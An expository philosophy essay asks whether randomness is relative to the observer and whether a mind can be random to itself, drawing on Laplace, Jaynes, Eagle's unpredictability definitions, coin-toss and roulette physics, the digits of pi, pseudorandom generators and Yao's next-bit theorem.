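# Is randomness relative to the observer, and can a mind be random to itself?

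## What "random" means, and the two questions

In ordinary speech, an event is random if it happens haphazardly, unpredictably or by chance. The standard example is a coin toss, but people also call lottery numbers, genetic mutations and the moment when a radioactive atom decays random. Experimenters depend on randomness to run fair trials, and engineers depend on it to keep messages secret. But "haphazard", "unpredictable" and "by chance" mean different things, and an event can fit one description without fitting the others.

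On one long-standing view, randomness is unpredictability, so an event is random only relative to a predictor. It is random for a predictor that, with its knowledge and computing power, cannot forecast it better than by using the base rate, the overall frequency of events of that kind. A predictor is anything that forms expectations from evidence, a theory and limited computing power, such as a gambler, a weather bureau or a computer program. The first question is whether all randomness depends on the predictor in this way, or whether some events are random for every possible predictor. The second is whether a mind can be random to itself, since it can try to forecast its own actions.

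### Credence, chance and determinism

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainty that something is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. A chance is a probability that belongs to the world, and it would remain even for someone who knew everything about the present. After a referee tosses a coin and covers it, an onlooker's credence in heads is still 1/2, but the chance of heads is now either 0 or 1, because the coin already lies one way or the other.

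Where someone knows the chance, it should guide the credence. The philosopher David Lewis called this rule the Principal Principle. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* it appears, with some complications left out, as

C(p | Ch(p) = x and E) = x

where C is a reasonable initial credence, Ch(p) is the chance of the outcome p, and E is the rest of the evidence. A person who knows that a bent coin has a 2/3 chance of heads, and knows nothing else that bears on the toss, should believe in heads to degree 2/3.

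A system is deterministic when its present state and the laws of nature fix its future. More strictly, a theory is deterministic if any two histories it allows that agree at one moment agree at every moment. In a deterministic world, a being who knew the whole present state and the laws could have a credence of 0 or 1 about everything to come, so chance in the sense above would have no work to do. (Some philosophers defend a looser notion of chance that survives determinism, and that debate is still open.)

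The word "random" can also describe either a process or its product. In *Probability and Randomness*, the philosopher Antony Eagle compares two results of tossing a fair coin 100 times, an unbroken run of heads and a jumble of heads and tails. Each exact sequence had the same chance, 1 in 2^100, yet only the jumble looks random. Eagle calls a process random if it involves genuine chance, and a product random if its series of outcomes is disorderly, however it came about. Mathematicians have defined this kind of disorder exactly without using chance.

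A random process doesn't always produce a patternless record, or the other way around. Someone might roll two fair dice repeatedly, writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. If dice are chancy, the process is random, but the record is a rather orderly string of 0s with a 1 in about every 36 places. A fixed rule can also produce digits in which nobody finds a pattern. And even without chance or disorder, a forecaster may fail to predict the next outcome because the process is deterministic but too hard to model.

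### Randomness as ignorance

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the observer-relative view in *Essay on probabilities*, based on a 1795 lecture. He held that every event follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun, and that "hazard" is people's name for causes they do not know. He argued that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew all the forces and the position of every thing, and could analyze all that data. In his view, a molecule of air moves on a path as regular as a planet's, and the two differ only because of our ignorance.

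Laplace's best illustration is a comet whose long tail terrified Europe in 1456. Edmond Halley later recognized it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its orbit, and put its closest approach to the sun at about the beginning of April 1759. The comet had followed the same laws in 1456, but by the 1750s people had become better at predicting it.

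This argument depends on Laplace's axiom that nothing occurs without a cause that produces it. If the axiom is false for some event, even the vast intelligence will be uncertain about that event. In 1974 the philosopher Henry Kyburg made a more modest claim, that randomness is a concept "relative to our body of knowledge". One can accept this without deciding whether every event has a cause.

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1990) described the mind projection fallacy, in which people mistake the contents of their own heads for features of the world. It has two forms. In the first, a person mistakes the products of imagination for real properties of nature. In the second, a person mistakes ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, and Jaynes thought that the orthodox reading of quantum theory makes this second mistake. On this account, randomness and disorder, unlike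 mass and length, "exist only in the eye of the observer".

In support, Jaynes points out that one could write a hundred different deterministic programs, each using a complicated rule to compute the time of the next event from the times of earlier ones. All of them could match the frequencies of the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, and show no sign of correlation. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no hope of finding it by gathering more data, and might announce that no rule existed. Ter Danielyan, in *Randomness is an unavoidably epistemic concept*, argues similarly from number generators whose output passes every test, and concludes that nobody could ever be justified in calling an event random in itself.

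This argument shows that no statistical test of a series can establish the absence of a cause, but not that a cause always exists or that the idea of an uncaused event is confused. An inspector can never quite rule out that a banknote is a perfect forgery, but whether it is genuine is still a fact about the note. An argument that certain events have no hidden cause would have to rest on something other than statistical tests, and neither Jaynes nor Ter Danielyan shows that such an argument is impossible.

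### Eagle's definitions

*Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) gives the most careful version of the view. Eagle starts from what scientists already call random. Biologists treat human mating as random with respect to blood group, and ecologists use random rainfall in models of soil moisture. They do this without first establishing that the processes are undetermined, and the processes would be just as random if the world were Newtonian and deterministic. Eagle therefore defines randomness by unpredictability and leaves determinism out of the definition.

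The central device is a prediction function. For a predictor P who uses a theory T, it takes M, the present state of the system as far as P can discern it, and t, the time that will elapse. It returns a probability for each state the system might be in after t, and P adopts these probabilities as credences. P's instruments limit how finely P can describe M, since no pressure gauge can distinguish two gases that differ in the position of one molecule. P's computing power limits which functions P can evaluate. Machine-learning researchers now define randomness with a similar limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) separates the structure in a body of data from its random information, which is whatever an observer with given computational limits cannot predict.

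A prediction function must also be *available*, which for Eagle means that P could reasonably use it, given the theory and the evidence. A gambler who simply becomes certain that 17 will come up has not predicted it, even if it does.

Two definitions follow. An event E is unpredictable for P if P's credence in E, after P has taken in the evidence and used the best available prediction function, is less than 1. And E is random for P if it is maximally unpredictable, which is to say that the evidence makes no difference:

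Pr(E | theory and present evidence) = Pr(E | theory alone)

Suppose that on a forecaster's theory it rains on 25% of days, with a probability of 0.55 after a wet day and 0.15 after a dry one. If it is raining today, the forecaster's credence in rain tomorrow rises from 0.25 to 0.55. That is short of 1, so tomorrow's rain is unpredictable, but the evidence has more than doubled the credence, so the rain is not random. Each further day ahead shrinks the gap between the forecast and the base rate to two-fifths of its previous size, so the credence in rain ten days ahead is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4^10, or about 0.2501. This still doesn't quite equal the base rate, but Eagle is willing to call the weather random when it is too far ahead for today's observations to be useful.

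Tosses of a loaded coin that lands heads seven times in ten meet the definition exactly. Suppose the last five tosses came up tails. On the theory that tosses are independent, the credence in heads is 0.7 both before and after anyone looks at those tosses. Randomness in this sense does not require even odds, so the next toss is random even though someone who always bets on heads will win 70% of the time.

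A coin with two heads has a prior and a posterior of 1, so the definition, taken literally, makes it both random and perfectly predictable. Eagle calls this case degenerate and would, if pressed, require at least two possible outcomes. Without that requirement, a mind that could only ever give one answer would count as random to itself.

### Whose prediction counts

The same event can be random for one person and not for another. Eagle's example is a thought experiment by the statistician R. A. Fisher, in which a woman claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenters give her eight cups, four of them with the milk first. The order must be random for her but not for the experimenters, who need to know it to interpret the result. Before she sips, her credence that a given cup had its milk first is 1/2, while theirs is 0 or 1. If she has the skill,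 tasting the tea will change her credence. If she lacks it, she has a one in 70 chance of sorting all eight cups correctly. The order need not involve any physical chance, because the experimenters may have computed it with an algorithm.

Eagle allows that perhaps nothing is random for a Laplacean god, while almost everything is random for a fungus, which evolved to respond to stimuli rather than anticipate them.

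Eagle argues that this does not make randomness subjective, because a predictor's capacities are objective facts about it. The precision of its observations, its computing power and its theory determine whether an event is random for it, regardless of anyone's opinion. Similarly, whether a shelf is out of reach depends on who is reaching, but a tape measure can settle the question. Two predictors who rationally disagree must differ in their theories, abilities or aims, and a record of their forecasts can show whose theory does better. Other writers allow much more latitude. *Rethinking how randomness is taught in K-12 statistics subjects* (2026) treats the different probabilities that differently informed observers give to one event as neither right nor wrong.

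The reply seems mostly right. It also answers Ter Danielyan's complaint that Eagle leaves open who is failing to predict what, and under what conditions, because the definition includes each of these. The weak point is the choice of theory. Eagle wants the theory that best fits the predictor's capacities, but grants that the trade-off between accuracy and detail depends on the situation, so there may not always be a single best theory.

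A harder case comes from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Someone regularly plays chess against a far stronger opponent and can foresee only the most obvious moves. Eagle gives three reasons why the opponent's moves are not random. First, the weaker player knows that the opponent reasons and plans, and so will never accept a theory on which the moves are independent of the position. Second, the weaker player can often make sense of the moves afterwards, which nobody can do with coin tosses. Third, judgments of randomness belong to a community of predictors rather than to an individual. The opponent belongs to that community and, Eagle assumes, can predict their own moves.

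The definition itself offers a plainer answer. Even a weak player can use the board to rule out illegal moves and most of the absurd ones, so the evidence does shift the player's credences, and the moves are unpredictable without being random. But the appeal to a community also affects whether someone can be random to himself. Suppose a man can't forecast his own choices at all, but his wife predicts nine in ten of them correctly. By Eagle's standard those choices are not random, because someone in the community can predict them. They have only what Eagle calls "personal unpredictability", a notion for which Eagle sees little use. If randomness always depends on what the community can predict, then being random to oneself is at best a private shortcoming, and we learn nothing about the choices from it.

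The question about minds, however, concerns the private case. The formal definition mentions only a predictor P, and P can be a single mind, even the one whose output is being predicted. The standard must still be the best available prediction. A mind is random to itself only if no model of itself that it could reasonably build and run would beat the base rate, so frequent surprise is not enough.

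The change brings two further difficulties. First, Eagle assumes that the chess player can predict their own moves, but whether agents can do this is in doubt. (Letting a system run and reading off the result does not count, since Eagle excludes this as "prediction by cheating".) Second, embedded prediction, made by a part of the system, differs from external prediction, made from outside it. An embedded prediction is itself an event in the system and may change what happens next. Eagle's prediction function reads the state M but does not allow for a prediction that changes M.

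### Relative to a theory and a measurement

Calude and Longo (2015), in *Classical, quantum and biological randomness as relative unpredictability*, agree that randomness is unpredictability, but they make it relative to an intended theory and a measurement, and leave out the community. They note that in classical physics a measurement always gives an interval, never an exact point. In the 1890s, Henri Poincaré found that when three bodies move under gravity, a difference too small to measure can grow into one that anybody can see. The resulting event has a cause that the measurement cannot detect. Randomness of this kind "pops out at the interface between us and the world" rather than belonging to either alone.

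Their test of prediction is also stricter than Eagle's. For an experiment that yields a single 0 or 1, a predictor is an algorithm that receives a finite amount of information about the surroundings and answers 0, 1 or "prediction withheld". It counts as correct only if, however often the experiment repeats, it never makes a wrong prediction and never permanently stops predicting. The probability of guessing k right answers with no wrong ones is at most (2/3)^k, which for 20 answers is about 1 in 3,300.

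But this test is all or nothing. A forecaster who is right 99 times in 100, but cannot tell which forecast will be wrong, fails it. So a forecaster's failure is closer to a sign of unpredictability in Eagle's sense than of randomness. The difference is large for a mind that tries to forecast itself, because such a mind is often less than certain about its next action, but it would be remarkable if it predicted its actions no better than the base rate does.

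### Randomness as chance

The main rival to all these accounts is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Commonplace Thesis, that something is random if and only if it happens by chance. Many scientists write as if it were true, and physicists and engineers still argue over its terms. *On stochastic realism and CP bias in diffractive dissociations* (2026) contrasts "stochastic realism", on which randomness is a substantial feature of reality, with "stochastic epistemicism", on which it reflects how we observe and describe things. The same contrast matters for security. According to *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026), a review of devices that draw random numbers from quantum effects, randomness that comes from the user's ignorance cannot guarantee security, since an attacker may know more. A guarantee requires proof that an attacker with given computing resources has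 no feasible method of prediction.

Chance and unpredictability do not always occur together. If each day's weather in the rain example happens by chance, tomorrow's rain is still not random in Eagle's sense, because today's rain helps to forecast it. Conversely, a deterministic system can magnify tiny differences until no observer can make useful predictions about it. Indeterminism does not guarantee chance either. The philosopher John Norton described a dome of a certain shape with a small mass at rest on its top. Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever or to slide off at any moment, and they give no probability for when it will slide.

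Both definitions have problems. If randomness is chance, and one of the deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics is correct, then no coin toss or clinical trial was ever random, and a great many scientists were mistaken to call them random, which does not seem right. Eagle's definition, as Eagle later acknowledged, works entirely through credences and explains little about why random events justify those credences. In that later work Eagle reserves "random process" for processes that involve chance, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "random".

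Randomness is merely apparent if a better informed or more powerful predictor would not find it. Laplace thought all randomness was apparent, and Jaynes thought that anyone who disagreed was projecting their own ignorance onto the world. Eagle's definition leaves the question open, because it allows for events that even a perfect reasoner who knew the exact state of the world and the correct theory could not foresee. Whether such events exist is a question about the world, and a coin, the digits of pi and a photon are useful cases to examine.

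### Three senses of "stochastic to itself"

"Stochastic" is the technical word for random, and calling a mind stochastic to itself can mean three different things. A mind's output is *unforeseen by itself* if the mind cannot know the output before producing it. For example, a clerk multiplying two six-digit numbers does not know the product until the calculation is done, although the two numbers already determine it. A mind is *random to itself* if its best model of itself predicts its output no better than the base rate. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who uses each throw equally often may carefully study their past games and present mood and still only be able to give each possible next throw a probability of one third. A mind is *chancy* if even its complete state and surroundings do not determine its output. An example is a machine that answers yes or no depending on whether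 an atom decays in the next second, when nothing in the present determines whether it will.

These conditions need not occur together. The clerk can see at a glance whether the product will be even and roughly how large it will be, so he is far from random to himself. If the player's throws come from a fixed rule in his brain that he cannot inspect, he is random to himself but not chancy. A machine that has a 99% chance of answering yes when a lamp is lit, and a 1% chance when it is dark, is chancy. But if the lamp is lit half the time and the machine can see it, the machine can forecast its own answers with 99% accuracy, compared with 50% by guessing.

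## A tossed coin

People settle disputes with a coin because nobody can foresee how it will land. But once the coin leaves the thumb, Newton's laws determine its path under gravity. If Laplace was right about randomness, someone who measured the launch precisely enough could predict the result, while it stayed random for everyone else. Physicists and statisticians have worked out how precise the measurement would have to be.

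### How speed and spin fix the face

Keller (1986), in *The Probability of Heads*, gave the simplest model. A very thin coin starts level, with heads up. The thumb sends it upward at speed u and sets it turning end over end at a steady rate ω. There is no air resistance, and the coin lands in something soft, such as sand, so it doesn't bounce. It comes down after a time of about 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and by then it has turned through an angle of

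2uω/g

If this is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns, the coin shows heads. Otherwise it shows tails.

Keller's typical toss leaves the thumb at 8 feet per second, rises one foot and stays up for half a second. The statistician Persi Diaconis had watched real tosses under a strobe light and found that they spin at about 38 turns per second. At that rate, Keller's coin makes 19 turns and lands heads. Each extra turn per second adds half a turn to the flight, so any spin between 37.5 and 38.5 turns per second gives heads, any spin between 38.5 and 39.5 gives tails, and so on.

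On a chart with upward speed along one axis and spin along the other, launches that give heads and launches that give tails form alternating bands. Each band is πg/2u radians per second wide along the spin axis, so the bands get thinner as the upward speed u rises. A coin thrown up at 16 feet per second stays in the air for one second, and its bands are half a turn per second wide. If it also spins twice as fast, it makes 76 turns, and the largest error in the spin that still gives the right forecast falls from about 1.3% to 0.3%.

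Suppose five onlookers watch Keller's typical toss. All know the upward speed exactly, and each has an instrument that reads 38 turns per second. They know nothing else about the spin, and their instruments' errors follow bell curves of different widths.

| Standard error of the instrument (turns per second) | Credence in heads |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.999% |
| 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 50.5% |
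| 2 | 50.0000002% |

The first onlooker can be nearly certain of heads. The last, watching the same toss, has measured the spin to within about 5% and can predict the result no better than someone who hasn't looked.

### The machine and the wobble

Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that Diaconis used it to show that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands the same way. Ordinary tosses vary because people never flick a coin twice with quite the same speed and spin.

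In *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007), Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery dropped Keller's assumption that the coin turns neatly end over end. When people toss a coin, the thumb usually also spins it like a Frisbee, which makes it wobble.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the geometry. Imagine an arrow of length 1 sticking out of the face that starts on top, so that it points straight up. A second arrow, the angular momentum, sums up the coin's rotation and keeps a fixed direction during the flight. The first arrow circles around the second and always makes the same angle ψ with it. When it has gone through an angle θ of its circuit, the height of its tip is

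cos²ψ + sin²ψ cos θ

The starting side is on top whenever this is positive. In a perfect end-over-end toss, ψ is 90°, the first term vanishes, and each side is on top for half of the circuit. At any other angle the first term is positive, so the starting side gets more than half. In a vigorous toss the hand may catch the coin at any point of the circuit, and the probability that it lands as it started is then

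p = 1/2 + (1/π) arcsin(cot²ψ)

for angles from 45° to 90°. At 85° this is 0.502, at 80° it is 0.510, and at 60° it is 0.608. Below 45° the coin never turns over at all. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, point out that someone who learned to make a wobbling coin look like a flipping one could win bet after bet.

Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery measured the wobble with high-speed film and with ribbons attached to coins. They predicted that an ordinary toss lands on its starting side about 51% of the time. This bias doesn't favor heads over tails, so someone who hasn't seen which side started up should still give heads a probability of one half.

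### Testing the bias with 350,757 flips

Earlier researchers had tossed coins many times (Karl Pearson made 24,000 tosses), but they had mostly not recorded which side was up at the start. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started*, therefore collected their own data. Forty-eight people, nearly all of them co-authors, tossed coins of 44 kinds, and some of them tossed for up to 12 hours in a day. In each run of about 100 tosses, they chose the first starting side at random and began each later toss with whichever side had just landed up. They caught the coin in the hand and filmed themselves, and an audit of the videos found nothing suspicious.

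The coin landed on its starting side in 178,079 of the 350,757 tosses, or 50.77%. That is about nine standard errors above 50%. Heads came up 50.01% of the time.

The tossers' same-side rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The highest rate came from someone who made only 2,800 tosses, and all four people above 53% made fewer than 4,000. Without those four, the overall rate falls to 50.60%, which is still clearly above one half. The bias also faded with practice, perhaps because people learn to toss with less wobble, though Bartoš and colleagues can't exclude tiredness or fading attention. They estimate that the same-side rate began at about 51.5% and that the bias might nearly vanish after 10,000 tosses. A more serious worry is that the tossers knew the hypothesis and could have nudged the results toward it. Bartoš and colleagues think this unlikely, but only an experiment that hid its purpose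 from the tossers could settle the question.

By the letter of Eagle's definition, then, a toss is not random for someone who has seen the starting side, because that evidence moves the credence from 50% to about 50.8%. The shift is tiny, and there is a standard way to measure it. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. When one answer has probability p, the uncertainty that remains is

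H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For p = 0.5077, the entropy is about 0.99983 bits, so seeing the starting side gives roughly 0.0002 bits of information about the result. Someone would have to see the starting side of nearly 6,000 tosses to gain one bit in total.

The edge looks larger in money. A gambler who stakes a dollar at even odds on the starting side gains 2p − 1 dollars per toss on average, or about $15 over 1,000 tosses. In the preprint, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) give $19, which is closer to what their estimate of 50.98% for the average tosser implies. They compare it with the $5 that a casino would make on similar bets from a perfect blackjack player and the $27 it would make at roulette. But luck moves the total by about $32 in either direction, so the gambler would still lose money in roughly three out of ten such series.

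### Beating the roulette wheel

Roulette offers a better opportunity, because casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the ball starts moving. A European wheel has 37 pockets, and a winning bet on one number pays 35 to 1, so an ordinary player loses an average of 2.7% of each stake. In *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, Small and Tse (2012) asked whether a player who measured the motion could do better.

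Small and Tse's model follows the ball as friction slows it on the outer rim. On a level table, the ball always leaves the rim at the same speed, however hard the croupier threw it. A player who knows the ball's current speed and how quickly it is slowing can therefore work out when it will leave. The ball then slides inward until it hits one of the metal deflectors above the wheel. If the player has also timed the wheel, the model gives the pocket that will be underneath at that moment. Small and Tse treated the bounces after that as random.

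In the first test they timed the ball and wheel by hand, pressing a button whenever each passed a fixed point. They predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins, which would have earned a return of 18%. They also named the exact pocket three times, compared with an average of 0.6 from guessing. The sample is small, and a guesser would get at least 13 halves right about 22% of the time.

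In the second test, a camera above the wheel took about 90 pictures a second over 700 spins. The predicted pocket came up more often than chance would explain, beyond the 99% confidence limit. A pocket about a quarter of the wheel before it, which the ball could reach only by bouncing backward, came up less often than chance. Most other pockets showed no clear difference from chance, so the bounces remove much of the forecast's accuracy but not all of it.

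Gamblers had reached the same conclusion earlier. The mathematician Edward Thorp, working with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, claimed an expected return of 44% on slightly tilted roulette wheels using a pocket-sized computer. In the late 1970s, physicists led by Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard took a computer hidden in a shoe to Las Vegas. In 2004, police arrested three people who had won £1.3 million at the Ritz casino in London, apparently with a laser scanner and mobile phones. They had broken no law and kept the money.

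### Why more precision never quite suffices

Poincaré saw that tiny differences have large effects in a roulette wheel, as they do in the motion of three bodies under gravity. Scientists now call this sensitivity to initial conditions. It can arise in two ways, which limit prediction differently.

Yong and Mahadevan (2010) note in *Probability, geometry, and dynamics in the toss of a thick coin* that the equations for a coin in free flight have exact solutions and are not chaotic. An error in the measured spin causes an error in the predicted final angle that grows only in proportion to the time in the air. Someone who measures the spin ten times as precisely can predict the angle equally well for a flight ten times as long. The result is sensitive to the spin because the coin turns many times and a quarter turn is enough to change the face.

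In a chaotic system, by contrast, errors multiply. If an error doubles every second, each tenfold improvement in the precision of the measurement extends the forecast by only 3.3 seconds. Bouncing has a similar effect on a coin, which is one reason the coin in these models lands in sand or in a hand.

Every real instrument has limited precision, so for any real predictor, some toss is fast enough to be random. Under Newton's laws, however, a sufficiently precise instrument could predict that toss too, so no toss is random for every possible predictor. The coin therefore fits Laplace's picture well. A gambler who thought the unpredictability was a property of the coin itself would be committing Jaynes's mind projection fallacy.

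But the coin can't show that all randomness is of this kind. The case for the coin is strong because physicists have a theory of which quantities determine the face, and because a machine that holds those quantities steady gets the same face every time. Anyone who makes the same claim about a photon has to find such quantities for it, or at least show that they could exist.

The machine shows that the launch determines how the coin lands, but not what determines the launch when a person tosses it by hand. If physical chance affects the nerves and muscles of the thumb, then even an observer who knew everything a minute before the toss could not predict how the coin would land, although one who measured the coin as it left the hand still could.

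### Why almost everyone arrives at one half

Some philosophers think the coin's probability of one half measures more than ignorance. Suppose one gambler thinks the spin is about 30 turns per second, give or take three, and another thinks it is about 45, give or take five. They disagree about how likely almost every launch is, yet both should give heads a probability extremely close to 1/2. Each gambler spreads credence smoothly over many thin bands, so neighboring bands of heads and tails get nearly equal shares.

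Keller proved more generally that for any continuous probability distribution over launches, the probability of heads approaches 1/2 as the distribution shifts toward higher speeds, even though the coin always starts heads up. Poincaré had made the same kind of argument about a wheel with alternating red and black sectors, and the mathematician Eberhard Hopf then developed the idea. It is now called the method of arbitrary functions, because the starting distribution can be almost any smooth function.

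The result depends on the physics as well as on what people don't know. One example is an old puzzle about how thick a coin must be to land on its edge one time in three. John von Neumann is said to have answered that the thickness should be about 0.354 of the diameter, which is correct if every orientation is equally likely. But a coin spinning end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, and Yong and Mahadevan calculate that it needs a thickness of 1/√3, or about 0.577, of the diameter. Someone who relied on von Neumann's assumption would wrongly expect this thicker coin to land on its edge half the time instead of a third.

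So there is a fact about the coin that ignorance alone does not supply, but it is less clear that this fact is a probability. The method derives the probability of heads from a probability distribution over launches, and Keller acknowledges that this probability can take any value from 0 to 1, depending on the distribution. A distribution entirely within the heads bands gives 1, and the Harvard machine produced launches of that kind. de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, distinguishes three senses in which a probability might be objective and argues that the method cannot establish that the dynamics make it objective in any of them. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist’s Guide to Deterministic Chance*, takes a middle position and builds chances for deterministic systems from the dynamics and the credences that a reasonable person could start with.

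The objection seems right about chance as the Principal Principle uses the word. Nobody who knew a real chance would have to abandon it on learning more about the present, but an onlooker who has measured the spin to a tenth of a turn per second should abandon the figure of one half. The method does establish that everyone whose information about the launch is coarse and smooth should agree on one half, whatever else they believe. It also explains why heads comes up in about half of all tosses, provided that people's launches spread smoothly over many bands. The mechanics of the coin does not guarantee that spread, which depends on how people toss coins.

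## Digits that look random: pi, pseudorandom generators and Chaitin's omega

People cannot predict a coin toss because they cannot measure the launch finely enough. Finding a digit of pi requires no measurement. A person can know exactly what pi is, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, and still not know its billionth decimal, only because they haven't calculated it. If the digit is random for that person, then limited computing power alone can make something random, even for an observer who knows every relevant fact.

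### A short program with disorderly output

The first 100 decimals of pi contain each digit between 8 and 14 times. A standard measure of unevenness, the chi-squared statistic, comes to 4.2, and about nine in ten batches of 100 fair random digits would score higher. Vitányi, in *Randomness*, notes that statistical surveys of pi's digits have found no significant deviation from randomness. Yet a program of a few lines can compute as many digits as anyone wants, for instance from John Machin's formula of 1706:

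π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

Suppose a stranger sees a hundred digits from deep inside pi and doesn't recognize them. The stranger can only give each possible next digit a probability of one tenth. A programmer who knows where the digits come from can compute the next one and be certain of it. Now suppose a schoolchild also knows where they come from, but has only a pencil and one minute. The child's theory and evidence determine the next digit, but the child can't run any prediction function that would produce it in that time. So by Eagle's definition, the next digit is random for both the child and the stranger.

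Regularity can be hard to see even in short strings. Vitányi compares these two:

01000110110000010100111001

10010011011000111011010000

The lower string came from flipping a quarter. The upper one lists the binary strings in order: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on.

The mathematician John von Neumann joked in 1951 that anyone who tries to make random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". Most computer programs that need random numbers now generate them by arithmetic.

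### Recovering a rule from five numbers

One of the simplest ways to do it is a linear congruential generator. It multiplies the last number by a fixed multiplier a, adds a fixed increment c, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed modulus m:

next x = (a·x + c) mod m

With a = 21, c = 17 and m = 100, the rule keeps only the last two digits of each result. Starting from 7, it gives 21 × 7 + 17 = 164, so the next number is 64. The numbers after that are 61, 98, 75, 92, 49, 46, 83 and 60, and the generator goes through all 100 possible numbers before it repeats.

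Now suppose an onlooker sees only 7, 64, 61, 98 and 75. The onlooker suspects a rule of this type but does not know a, c or m. The differences between neighboring numbers are 57, −3, 37 and −23. Subtraction cancels c, so each difference is a times the one before it, give or take a multiple of m. It follows that the square of a difference, minus the product of the differences on either side of it, must be a multiple of m:

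(−3)² − 57 × 37 = −2,100

37² − (−3) × (−23) = 1,300

The largest number that divides both is 100, so m is 100 or a divisor of 100. Since m must be larger than 98, which has appeared, it is 100. The multiplier must turn 57 into −3, which is equivalent to 97 modulo 100. The only multiplier below 100 that works is 21, which gives 57 × 21 = 1,197. Then 64 − 21 × 7 = −83, which is equivalent to 17, so c is 17. The onlooker can now predict that the next number is 92.

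Seeing five numbers has raised the credence that the next is 92 from 1/100 to 1. Anyone who guesses the type of rule can find the rule itself with a little algebra. Jaynes thought that an experimenter who didn't know the rule behind such a series would have almost no hope of finding it from more data, which is too pessimistic here. Even someone who never finds the rule might notice that the last digits are 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, each of which is the previous one plus 7, with any tens dropped.

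### Passing every fast test

Cryptographers need generators that resist this kind of attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. They therefore require the output to pass every fast test, not just those on some list. A pseudorandom generator uses a fixed rule to stretch a short string of random bits, the seed, into a long string. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (Shen, 2009) gives the example of a 1,000-bit seed stretched into 10 billion bits.

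A test is any program that reads a string of that length and answers yes or no. For a good generator, every fast test answers yes about as often on the generator's outputs as on coin tosses:

|Pr(yes on an output) − Pr(yes on coin tosses)| = ε, with ε negligible

"Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length k. "Negligible" means ε shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k as k grows.

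At most 2^1,000 of the 2^10,000,000,000 strings of that length are outputs, so a program could test a string by trying every seed to see whether any of them produces it. This does not make the requirement impossible to meet, because a program that tries about 10^301 seeds is far from fast.

The next-bit test is closer to prediction in the ordinary sense. A predictor reads the output up to some point and guesses the next bit. A generator passes if no fast predictor, at any position, is right with probability more than negligibly above 1/2. This matches Eagle's definition of randomness, with the earlier bits as the evidence and a fast program as the predictor, except that the evidence may shift the credence by a negligible amount.

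In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes the next-bit test if and only if it passes every fast test. It is easy to show that a generator that fails the next-bit test also fails some fast test. If a program guesses a certain bit correctly 60% of the time, a test can run that program and return yes when the guess is right. The test returns yes on 60% of the generator's outputs but only 50% of coin-toss strings, so the generator fails it.

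For the other half, suppose a fast test returns yes with probability ε higher on the generator's outputs than on coin tosses. We can form a sequence of n-bit strings in which string i takes its first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. String 0 is then all coin tosses, and string n is all generator output. The probability of a yes rises by ε in total over the n steps from string 0 to string n, so at some step i it rises by at least ε/n.

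A predictor can exploit that step. It takes the true bits before position i, fills position i with a coin toss b, fills the remaining positions with more coin tosses, and runs the test. If the answer is yes, it guesses that the true bit is b, and otherwise it guesses the opposite. Let p be the probability of a yes when b is the true bit, and q the probability when b is the wrong one. The predictor is right with probability

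p/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 + (p − q)/2

Replacing the coin toss at step i with the true bit raises the probability of a yes from (p + q)/2 to p. This rise of (p − q)/2 equals the predictor's advantage over guessing, so that advantage is at least ε/n.

If no fast predictor can guess the next bit better than chance, no fast test can find any other flaw in the sequence. Any such test can be converted into a predictor, but the predictor's guaranteed edge is much smaller. A test with a 10% edge on strings of a million bits guarantees a predictor with an edge of only one in 10 million.

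Yao's theorem also explains why programs can safely use these numbers in place of coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* gives the example of quicksort, which sorts a list by making random choices. If quicksort ran noticeably slower with pseudorandom choices, timing it would be a fast test for telling them from coin tosses.

### Could every coin toss be pseudorandom?

Shen uses these generators to ask where the disorder of real coin tosses comes from. If people toss a coin a million times and compress the record with gzip, a common compression program, the record will never shrink by more than 1%, however often they repeat the experiment. This is because fewer than one in 2^10,000 of all possible records can shrink that much. Shen thinks this regularity should be called a law of nature, since anyone can check it by experiment.

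In a deterministic world, the law does not follow from the dynamics alone. Shen imagines a system whose state is a number from 0 up to 1. At each step the number doubles and loses its whole part. An observer records each state as 0 if it is below 0.5 and as 1 otherwise. Starting from 0.3125, the states are 0.3125, 0.625, 0.25 and 0.5, so the record is 0101, which is the binary expansion of 0.3125. The system mixes its states thoroughly, but all the disorder in the record comes from the starting number.

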